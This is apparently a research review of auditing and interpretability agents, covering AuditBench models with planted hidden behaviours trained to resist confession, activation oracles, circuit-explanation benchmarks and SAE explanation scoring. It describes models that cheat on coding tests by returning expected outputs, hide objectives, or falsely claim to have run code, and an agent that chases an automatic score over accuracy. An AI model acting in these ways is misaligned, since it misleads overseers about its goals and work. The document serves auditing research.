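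Tools that used internals had mixed results. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% across the five tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. One of the better results was on a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The default agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs, while an agent that used SAE features about AI governance and regulation to guide its questions identified it in 8. However, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which don't use internals, each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

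The way the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest kind, which the researchers trained on conversations and with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

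### Why agents miss what their tools reveal

Some tools produced good evidence but didn't help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To study it, they ran each tool on each target without an agent and gave the output to a judge model that knew the planted behaviour. The judge decided whether each piece of output revealed the behaviour or pointed clearly towards it. They found three causes of the gap by comparing these results with the agent's success rate and reading its runs.

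One problem is that agents underuse good tools. The agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Agents with prefilling often made the model begin with words it would probably have produced anyway, which reveals little. Scaffolding helps because it supplies the variety and persistence that the agent lacks. The researchers expect this problem to shrink as agents become more capable, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026.

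Another cause is noise. With the Petri reports, the agent noticed in 41 of 64 runs that a model agreed with users even when they were wrong, compared with 17 for the default agent. But on a model that secretly prioritises animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, and agents that read the reports asked the target model about a third as many questions of their own. In half of these runs, those questions followed up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that the default agent almost never raised. Steering towards honesty misled agents more directly, because the steered models often admitted to problems they didn't have.

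Agents also had trouble turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. Its SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheating. The Petri reports on another model described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but agents misread it as sycophancy.

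The judge in this comparison had an advantage because it already knew what behaviour to look for. A feature about programming formats looks like strong evidence to someone who knows that the model cheats on programming tests, but to an agent without that knowledge it is one item in a long list. A good score from such a judge shows that the evidence is there, but not that an auditor who hadn't been told the behaviour could have recognised it.

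### What a list of ten guesses is worth

An AuditBench run counts as a success if any one of its ten guesses is right. This is a sensible way to compare tools when the researchers know the answer, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model can't tell from a list of ten guesses alone which, if any, are right.

If each successful list contains exactly one correct guess, a guess picked at random is right about 1 time in 28 for the default agent and 1 time in 17 with the best tool. These figures slightly understate the agent's accuracy, because a list may contain the right answer in two forms. Some of the "wrong" guesses may also describe real behaviours, since Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the habits Llama already had. Even so, the benchmark's 58% does not mean that 58% of the agent's guesses are right. The list is better treated as ten suggestions for further tests, which is a manageable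 number, and testing a specific guess is much easier than thinking of it.

The benchmark also can't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a model with no hidden behaviour, because all 56 targets have a planted behaviour and the agent's instructions assume one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign models alongside three saboteurs. A person working with an auditing agent flagged neither benign model, but two models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

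*Distill to Detect* (2026) reused AuditBench's agent on models with planted preferences and counted the agent's final report as correct only if it named the exact preference, such as a liking for owls. A report that the model "seems biased" counted as a failure. The agent did have some help, because its instructions told it to look for a preference of some kind.

### Whether access to internals helps

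A tool that uses a model's internals can appear useful only because the agent asked better questions while it had the tool. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. If someone could learn the behaviour just by talking to the model, a successful audit doesn't show that looking inside helped.

They state the point as a limit. Let *D* be some examples of the model's decisions, *V* the model's own explanation of them, *X* a new input and *Y* the decision the model will make on it. Let *W* be the output of an internal tool. Adding *W* to *D* and *V* can raise the best achievable accuracy in predicting *Y* by at most

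√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where *I* is the information that *W* gives about *Y* beyond what *D*, *V* and *X* already give. If the model's own explanation already makes its decisions predictable, *I* is zero and even a perfect internal tool can't improve the prediction.

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models and controlled what each would reveal about itself. The models made yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled fields. In one scenario, a model uses facts such as a car's colour and horsepower to decide whether to buy it. Each model followed a randomly generated rule that used one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a false explanation that named unrelated fields, and a third learned no explanation.

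An agent received ten decisions by a target model, plus the output of one tool, and wrote a hypothesis about the rule behind the decisions. Another language model then used that hypothesis to predict the target's decisions on 90 other inputs. The decisions were split roughly evenly between yes and no, so guessing would score about 50%.

| What the agent had besides ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
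|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, two internal tools, gradients and relevance patching, helped by about 3 to 5 points. Gradients measure how sensitive the decision is to small changes in each field's representation, and relevance patching is a related way to score how much each field contributed. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of a computation, gave no reliable benefit.

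Zhong and colleagues trace the difference to what the tools measure. On some of the car models, whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, 19% in gradient scores, and at most 2.3% in SAE and logit-lens readouts. Several of those readouts varied mainly with which field they were reading. A model represents the car's colour whether or not colour affects the decision, so a tool that only detects the colour won't help an agent find the rule.

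Relevance patching improved the agents' choice of fields more than their predictions. An agent can know that horsepower matters without knowing the cut-off. For models without explanations, the tool raised the agents' score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. Its lead was larger when agents had fewer examples, reaching about 10 points when they had three decisions instead of ten.

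The gains may be hard to extend. Claude Code spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the agent, and the best version beat relevance patching alone by only 1 to 2 points, which is mostly within the margin of error. However, Pando tests how informative the tools are, not how well an agent searches. Its agents couldn't choose their own inputs, whereas a real audit consists largely of deciding what to try next.

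#### Activation oracles and other text readouts

Activation oracles could solve part of the tool-to-agent problem by giving the agent sentences instead of lists of features. In AuditBench they were one of the two best kinds of internal tool, and they beat the default on 8 of the 14 behaviours in the easiest group of models, but later tests were less encouraging.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes tests on an ordinary reasoning model with no planted behaviour. About half of the oracle's answers were vague enough to apply to almost any problem. Others were specific and wrong. While the model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

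Correct answers were hard to interpret too. Much of an oracle's training consists of identifying the words around the point where the researchers took the activations, so it may just repeat nearby text. The researchers tested for this with pairs of puzzles, one complete and one with key information missing. They inserted the same words into the target's reasoning in both cases and asked the oracle whether the target lacked information. The oracle's answers should have differed, because the target was confused in only one case, but they matched in 53 of 54 pairs. The oracle is also a capable language model and sometimes answered just as well without activations.

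Part of this is fixable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that better training data made the oracles' answers somewhat less vague and somewhat less likely to be invented. The improved oracles were also better at giving different answers for the same words in different contexts.

Another tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses one copy of a model to turn an activation into text and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards text that lets the second copy rebuild the activation accurately. Anthropic tried this on the model from the human auditing game, without giving the auditor access to the training data. The auditor found the hidden objective 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and under 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. These rates can't be fairly compared with the earlier investigator's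 13%, because that investigator could search the training data for the source of the model's odd habits.

This is the clearest evidence here that reading a model's internals can help an auditor find a hidden objective, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The text can also be false. In one example, it quoted a phrase about a white jacket that didn't appear in the conversation. False statements about the model's reasoning are harder to check than that error, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

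### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Success in an auditing game shows that an agent can find a particular kind of behaviour in a model trained in a particular way. AuditBench gives direct evidence that training matters, since the same behaviours were more than twice as hard to find in some models as in others. No one knows which of these models, if any, resembles a model that picked up a bad behaviour during normal training.

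This uncertainty affects how reassuring a clean audit can be. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls to 11% if audits catch 51% of such behaviours, as on AuditBench's easiest models, but only to 16% if they catch 22%, as on the hardest.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that develop gradually over the whole of training. Sheshadri and colleagues point to work by Minder and colleagues, who found that training a model on one narrow thing changes a small, readable part of its internal activity. A behaviour that develops gradually might leave no such trace. This difference could help activation oracles in particular, because they are good at noticing when researchers push a model's activity slightly in one direction, and planting a behaviour may have a similar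 effect.

When a behaviour has been planted for a test, auditors also have a clean version of the model from before the planting, which they may not have when looking for natural behaviours. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested how much this matters by building activation oracles from two models that already had odd behaviours, one a preference for Italian food and the other a fixation on military submarines. The Italian-food oracle was bad at detecting the Italian-food preference in other models but detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle built from a clean model. The submarine oracle was bad at detecting the submarine fixation but could detect the Italian-food preference.

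Their explanation, a simplified intuition, is that an oracle learns to describe what changes from one text to the next. If a preference for Italian food is present in the activations throughout the oracle's training, and no correct answer mentions it, the oracle learns to ignore it. The experiment is a worst case, because the models the oracles were built from had the behaviour at full strength. But if a behaviour arises early in training, there is no clean earlier model to build an oracle from. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes a related blind spot in fine-tuned oracles. The concept that the oracle failed to name was still detectable inside it, and the oracle was usually confident in its wrong answer.

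Planted behaviours can be harder to find than natural ones in some ways. AuditBench's models were trained to resist confessing their behaviours, while a natural behaviour may not be concealed like this. Researchers can also plant a behaviour too weakly. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened a set of AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B for how clearly they displayed their supposed behaviours, and used only seven. An agent may therefore fail to find a behaviour because the model barely shows it.

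Zhong and colleagues argue that negative results still generalise, since a method that fails in a simple, controlled setting is unlikely to work in a harder one. This argument is reasonable for tools that failed to find plainly labelled fields in a small model, but less convincing for agents that failed on AuditBench's most heavily trained models, which may be harder to audit than many natural cases.

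Auditing agents have found behaviours that no one planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent brought out several in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what the developers called a "spiritual bliss" state. Researchers can't calculate a success rate from these discoveries, because they don't know how many other behaviours the agent missed.

Kane and colleagues test for natural behaviours one at a time. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a small, random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to display it openly. They compare the model's score after this restricted training with its score after training all of those parameters. A ratio near 1 means the restriction made little difference.

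Kane and colleagues tried this method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Other researchers had run a large automated search and found prompts that trigger these false claims, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours, which matches the search results. They have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before using the method, because the training needs examples of that behaviour.

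## Comparing agents' explanations with published human ones

Khan and colleagues could grade HyVE because they knew the program behind each of their small models. Researchers don't have such a program for ordinary language models, but for a few behaviours they have located a circuit and published an account of what each part does. An agent can be tested by giving it the same circuit and comparing its account with the published one. Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and examined whether it was a good test. Their agent appeared competitive with the human experts but did only about as well as one-shot labelling, and neither result turned out to be very informative.

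### The agent and the six circuits

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and studied one component at a time. It started with some example prompts, the position in the text to examine, and initial readings from attention patterns and the logit lens. After each batch of results, it proposed two to five hypotheses and designed experiments to choose between them, partly on new prompts it wrote. Its instructions required it to use activation patching. It finished by describing the component in one to three sentences. The system then grouped all the components of a circuit by function and described each group. The one-shot version used the same language model.

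The six published analyses cover five tasks, one of them in two different models:

| Task | Target model | Example of what the model does | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Works out who receives a drink | 18 | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | The same | 14 | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Ends a war that began in 1732 in a later year | 12 | 2 |
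| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | Adds the O to "CE" for Chief Executive Officer | 8 | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | Recalls the colour of a pencil from a list | 27 | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | Recalls which object is in Box F | 61 | 4 |

The indirect-object circuit is the best-known example. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In the published account, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. "S-inhibition" heads use this signal to make later heads attend less to "John", and "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the end. Two "negative name mover" heads make the correct answer less likely, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident.

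The system's description of each component, its grouping of the components, and its description of each group can all be compared with a published analysis. The wording will differ even when two accounts agree, so a judge model, GPT-5, matched the system's descriptions to the published roles.

High agreement is sometimes easy to achieve. In the greater-than circuit, the four components with one role are all MLPs and the eight with the other role are all attention heads, so an agent could reproduce the published grouping by sorting the components by type. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 of the 61 heads share one role, so an agent that gave every head that role would agree with the paper on about two-thirds of them.

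The initial readings can also reveal the answer. In a run on head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), a name mover in the indirect-object circuit, the readings showed that the head put 81% to 87% of its attention on the recipient's name in the three prompts the agent cited. The logit lens showed that the head most strongly promoted the same name as the next word. A competent reader could write the published description from those readings alone, so further experiments could do little to improve the score. This may be one reason the agent did not clearly outperform one-shot labelling.

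### Published labels can be wrong

In this comparison, an agent loses marks when it disagrees with the paper. Haklay and colleagues checked disagreements against the target models and found that the published label was not always accurate. One head that a paper had classed as a previous-token head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 examples. An agent that said this head usually does something else would have lost marks for an accurate observation.

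They also examined all 40 of the "value fetcher" heads in the entity-tracking circuit. According to the published account, these heads attend to the object in the box the prompt asks about and copy it to the answer. On 500 examples, some heads behaved as described. Head 15.5 attended most to the correct object 90% of the time, and the logit lens never showed it favouring a wrong object from the prompt. Head 24.5 attended most to the correct object only 17% of the time and favoured a wrong one 66% of the time. Overall, 28 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in fewer than half of the examples.

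The causal evidence against the label is weaker. Haklay and colleagues applied activation patching to each head and counted how often the correct object became at least 1% more probable, which would suggest that the head had been suppressing the right answer. For every head, this happened in at most 18% of examples. The 40 heads might therefore fetch the object as a group, as the paper claims, while many contribute little or do something else as well. The label could then be reasonable for the group but a poor answer key for individual heads.

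The published categories also sometimes overlap. Head 11.23 in the same circuit appears under three of the four roles, and head 12.23 under two. An agent that puts each head in only one cluster can't reproduce these overlaps, however well it understands the circuit.

### The same answer can come from different work

An agent can label an attention head a "name mover" by changing the head's output and seeing the model's answer change, by glancing at one attention pattern, or by guessing. If an evaluation compares only the final descriptions, all three methods get the same score.

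In the run on head 9.9, the agent wrote sentences with other verbs, such as "talked to" and "listened to", reversed the order of the names, and added a third person. It also planned a test with a company and a client in place of people. Reversing the names was a sensible way to test one of its early hypotheses, that the head simply favours the first person mentioned. The one-shot system can't do any of this. Haklay and colleagues regard this ability as the main advantage of an agent, but their scores could not reflect it.

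The comparison also does not check claims that go beyond the published label. The agent's final report on head 9.9 correctly stated that the head picks out the recipient. It added that the head works only for human names, that it tends to pick the first-mentioned candidate when there are several, and that it carries information about the name's position rather than its identity. The last claim seems to conflict with the published account, in which the head copies the name itself.

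Work on agents in other sciences suggests that an agent can reach a good final answer while using evidence poorly. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined runs in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In 68% of transcripts the agent gathered a result and didn't use it, and in 53% it stated a hypothesis and never tested it. The rate of ignored evidence was highest, at 82%, on routine computational workflows. These include the tasks the agents solved most reliably, so judging by accuracy alone would have made the routine workflows look like the agents' most careful work. The study tested older models such as GPT-4o, and one of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also labelled the transcripts, so the exact rates may not apply to current interpretability agents.

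### Reciting and guessing

Another drawback of using published analyses as an answer key is that the agent's language model may have been trained on them. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the indirect-object circuit without web access or experiments. Claude named the original paper, listed the heads with their roles, and put 16 of the 18 heads in their published groups, including all of the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads. It made a few mistakes, such as also listing a previous-token head among those that detect repeated names. GPT-5, the judge, recalled parts of the circuit too, though less accurately.

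This wasn't obvious from the agent's ordinary work. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's vocabulary. One exception was the one-shot system's description of head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Claude's answers were also imperfect, which might have reassured a reviewer that it was working from the data.

Screening transcripts for signs of recall can therefore miss a lot. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools, used a judge model for this screening. The judge found clear evidence of recall in 7 of 72 attempts and suggestive evidence in 17 more. Most of the flags concerned one of the three tools, with 17 of its 24 attempts flagged. The judge also flagged slightly more attempts when the agent had access to the paper, so some flagged details may have come from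 the paper rather than from memory.

An agent doesn't need to remember a paper to guess its conclusion. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude repeatedly said it didn't recognise the circuit and couldn't name any heads. It still inferred from one example sentence that some heads must link each object to its box, others must find the box in the question, and later ones must copy the object to the end. That is broadly what the paper found. Researchers have published circuits mainly for simple tasks, which can be done in only a limited number of ways.

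Because of the risk of recall, Khan and colleagues also left out the two indirect-object tasks that came with the collection of circuits they used for their benchmark.

### Shuffling the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its experimental results or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results. Whenever either system used a tool on the indirect-object task, they shuffled a copy of the output, for example by assigning the logit lens probabilities to the wrong words. They then mixed the two:

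(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

At α = 0 the system receives the real result, and at α = 1 it receives only the shuffled one. The experiment used seven values of α, with three runs each. Accuracy hardly changed until α reached about 0.7, then fell sharply for both the agent and the one-shot system.

The fall is good evidence that neither system was simply answering from memory. The example sentences and the head's number were still intact at the highest noise level, and a system would have needed nothing else to recall an answer.

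The flat stretch below 0.7 is harder to interpret. The agent may have filled the gaps from memory, or the pattern may have remained visible through the noise. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the recipient's name and very little on any other word. At α = 0.7, the mixed result shows about 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on the name and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 on some random word. In any one prompt, the random word looks more important. But if the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the 0.56 lands on different words while the 0.24 stays on the recipient's name, so a careful reader could still work out what the head does. At α = 0.9, only 0.08 is left on the name.

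The experiment also can't measure how much memory helps when the results are clean. A system might recognise a head from the data and then describe it from memory, and its accuracy would still collapse once the data became unreadable. The agent's instructions to base its conclusions only on actual results may also have contributed to the fall, since an agent that followed them would describe the noise even if it remembered the right answer. Haklay and colleagues ran this test only on the indirect-object task, so it doesn't address informed guessing on the other tasks.

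#### Evidence that points the other way

Shuffling weakens the evidence for the remembered answer without supporting a different one. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, used a more revealing method on 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. They made one version of each dataset without the evidence for the correct answer and another with evidence for a different answer. For example, they could move a gene's activity from one type of cell to another. They then ran the same agents on every version.

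Agents running on three Claude models answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they answered 83% correctly with no data. Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when they removed the evidence and followed the evidence when they reversed it. By that standard, accuracy was 41%. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data and chose it anyway as the only option left.

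Familiar gene names seem to have caused much of the problem. When Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the questions with a meaningless code, the agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while their accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs in which the agents followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could already analyse the data, but they often let what they already knew override it.

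Zhang and Li also prove that no score based only on a run with the original data can determine how an agent would respond to different data. Two agents could produce the same transcript and answer on the original data but respond differently if it changed, so reading the transcript more closely wouldn't distinguish them.

Researchers can apply a similar control to circuits by renumbering the heads in a layer, which doesn't change the model's behavior because the heads' outputs are added together. An agent that recited "9.9 is a name mover" from memory would then be describing the wrong head. Renumbering would not prevent an agent from guessing the heads' roles from the task. To prevent that, researchers would have to change the mechanism while keeping the task the same, much as *SciGame* (2026) pairs real scientific laws with altered versions to see which ones agents report.

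Memory matters less when the source is obscure. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) contains 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories, including notebooks that few people have read. Without tools or data, Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't recall the source's conclusion for any of them and worked out the answer to only two. Wan and Zhu also changed the facts in some of the simulated laboratories while keeping the agent's starting materials word for word the same. In 8 of the 10 cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion matched the new facts. This is encouraging for interpretability agents that study new models, where there is no published answer to remember, but it doesn't solve the problem of memory in tests that rely on a handful of famous circuits.

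### Swapping heads instead of comparing texts

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published explanation because it tests an agent's clusters of attention heads against the model itself. Exchanging two heads' weights (the numbers they learned in training) should barely affect the model if the heads do the same job, but should change its predictions if they do different jobs.

A head's weights fall into two parts. The KQ part determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV part determines what it writes once it has attended. The researchers swap each part separately and compare the model's predictions for the next word before and after. They measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The distance between heads *h₁* and *h₂* is

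dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ · (√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)).

They measured this on 40 examples for every pair of heads in a circuit. They then scored the clusters with the silhouette, a standard measure of how well a grouping fits a set of distances. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other cluster. As the documentation for scikit-learn's *silhouette_score* defines it, the head's score is

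s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which runs from −1 to 1. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all heads.

In an invented example with four heads, swapping the OV parts of heads A and C changes the model's prediction from 90% "Mary" and 10% "John" to 50% each. The divergence between the two predictions is about 0.10, and its square root is about 0.32. The corresponding figure for the KQ parts is 0.68, so the distance between A and C is ½ · (0.32 + 0.68) = 0.50. The distance from A to B is 0.15, and the distance from A to D is 0.70.

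If the agent groups A with B, and C with D, then for head A, *a* is 0.15 and *b* is (0.50 + 0.70)/2 = 0.60. Its score is (0.60 − 0.15)/0.60 = 0.75. If the agent instead groups A with C, and B with D, *a* is 0.50 and *b* is (0.15 + 0.70)/2 = 0.425, so A's score falls to −0.15. The score is negative because A is closer to the other cluster than to its own.

#### The scores

Haklay and colleagues compared the systems' clusters with the published ones and with random groupings:

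| Task | Random | Published | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (GPT-2) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object (Pythia) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

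Random groupings score below zero because *b* uses the nearest other cluster, which is usually closer to the head than its own when clusters are random. Both systems beat this baseline on every task, so their clusters reflect something real about the models. But their average scores are close to zero or negative, and the agent again does not consistently beat one-shot labelling.

The published clusters don't score very well either. None of the five has an average silhouette above 0.25, which a common rule of thumb treats as the minimum for even weak structure. On the coloured-objects task, the experts' clusters score 0.02, the same as the average one-shot run. On acronyms, the best run of each system scores almost twice as high as the experts' clusters. Either these runs found a better grouping than the paper did, or the measure rewards something other than shared function, and the scores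 don't show which.

Haklay and colleagues also checked whether runs with higher silhouette scores matched the published clusters more closely. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the runs in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.74 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, 0.51 for acronyms, 0.38 for entity tracking, 0.32 for coloured objects and 0.03 for the indirect-object task in Pythia.

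The two indirect-object results differ greatly, even though the task is the same and the roles are mostly the same. One possible reason is that four of the 14 Pythia heads are alone in their published groups. A lone head scores 0 by convention, so the average could be no more than 10/14, or 0.71, even if the other heads were perfectly separated. The published clusters may also be wrong, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily count against the measure and a high one can't fully validate it.

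#### What the swap leaves unchecked

The silhouette score depends only on which heads are grouped together, not on how the agent describes them. An agent that sorted the heads perfectly but swapped the labels "name mover" and "induction head" would get the same score. The measure can support the claim that several heads share a function, but the agent's account of that function needs a separate test.

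Two heads can also seem interchangeable when swapped because neither has much effect on the 40 examples, even if they do unrelated things on other inputs. Conversely, two heads in distant layers, like GPT-2's duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3, might do the same job but need input in different forms, so swapping their weights could break both.

The method cannot score some circuits, such as the greater-than circuit. It compares only attention heads, so it leaves out the MLPs that carry out the comparison in that circuit. The circuit's eight heads all have the same published role, so they form a single group. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the silhouette is defined only when there are at least two groups.

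Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose between runs, since both systems gave quite different results from run to run. It could help because it needs no answer key, and an agent can't score well by reciting published findings if no one has studied the model. But it doesn't show whether the agent ran the experiments it reported, or whether those experiments support its conclusions.

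## What happens when agents work towards an automatic score

The usual scores for SAE features grade the written explanation itself, unlike the weight-swap measure. The scoring is automatic, so an agent can check a draft's score and revise the draft to raise it. This is useful only if better explanations get higher scores.

### Detection and fuzzing

In 2023, OpenAI introduced simulation, a method that predicts a neuron's activations from its description but takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests that take less compute, in which a judge model only answers yes or no. The software for these tests, Delphi, comes from the research group EleutherAI. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), most current work uses Delphi or OpenAI's method.

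In detection, the judge reads an explanation and a few short texts, and decides for each text whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In an example from the judge's instructions, the explanation is about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The correct answer is yes for two of the five texts, one that mentions a tight end and one that mentions players at tackle and guard. It is no for the other three, which mention a defensive end, the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, and rules about advertising on videos.

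A judge could easily say yes to all three football texts, since a defensive end also plays a football position. It would then accept both activating texts and reject two of the other three. One common way to turn such answers into a score is balanced accuracy:

½ · (share of activating texts accepted + share of other texts rejected)

Here that is ½ · (2/2 + 2/3), or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. For their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature.

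In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the explanation. The answer is yes when "tight end" is marked, and no when "defensive" and "to the" are marked.

An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. Delphi's explanation of one feature, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could match a marked "is" to the description. But most English sentences contain a verb like that, so the description didn't help the judge pick out the sentences that activate the feature.

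Both scores agree moderately well with human ratings. Across 81 explanations, the rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. But both scores have a weakness because the non-activating texts are usually a random sample. Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only when it means the side of a river. Random texts rarely mention banks of any kind, so the explanation "the word 'bank'" would score about as well as the correct one. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest taking the non-activating texts from similar features instead.

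### The SPAR study

Parkhamchuk and Payne tested what an agent does with these scores, in a project for the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They first checked Delphi's explanations by hand for the first 50 features of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. An explanation had to cover most of the feature's activations, be brief, hold in edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

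Nineteen of the 50 descriptions failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was about what the model would write next. Three were hard to read, including one that used 89 words where 14 were enough. Two were false, including one that described a feature as detecting "short substrings" when it responded to tokens ending in "u".

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these failures. It could sample texts at every level of activation, write texts designed to break its own hypothesis, steer the model, and score its drafts. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and judged all of them. For comparison, human interpretability researchers wrote explanations with the help of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, where they could try their own prompts and steer the model. Twenty-seven features had scores for all three methods:

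| | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The embedding score measures whether activating texts are closer in meaning to the explanation than other texts are. The three methods score similarly on it, so the overall average makes the experts look better than they did on the two main tests, detection and fuzzing. On those, the experts averaged about 58%, compared with 79% for the agent and 82% for Delphi.

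#### Why careful explanations scored worst

For one feature, Delphi's explanation was just the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation, which also covered "thus far" and the "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute this to the distribution of activations. A feature's strongest activations often follow a clean pattern, but weaker ones make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier. An explanation that covers them needs qualifications, which the judge has trouble applying. One expert explanation, about grammatical words used in unusual ways, was accurate in manual tests but scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, well below chance.

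Part of the problem may be the judge model, Haiku 4.5. Any text that contains "so far" fits both explanations of the first feature, so a competent judge should have done about as well with the longer explanation as with the shorter one. A stronger model might narrow the gap.

A better judge would help less with features that concern the model's output. The experts found that one feature anticipates a next word related to applications. Their explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. In detection, the judge looks at what is in a text, so an explanation of what comes after the text gives it little to look for.

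#### What the agent did to raise its score

About 15% of the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined were output-related in this way. They had given the agent a steering tool for these cases, but the agent rarely used it because steering results don't improve detection or fuzzing scores. If the agent had found and reported the next-word effect, its score would probably have fallen, as the experts' scores did.

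On another feature, the agent ran five rounds of tests on four hypotheses, then stopped experimenting and made 45 attempts in a row to rephrase its explanation for a 2% improvement. A gain that small may be luck. With 200 test texts and accuracy near 75%, the standard error of a score is about 3 percentage points, so the highest score among 45 equally good phrasings could easily be 2 points above the average.

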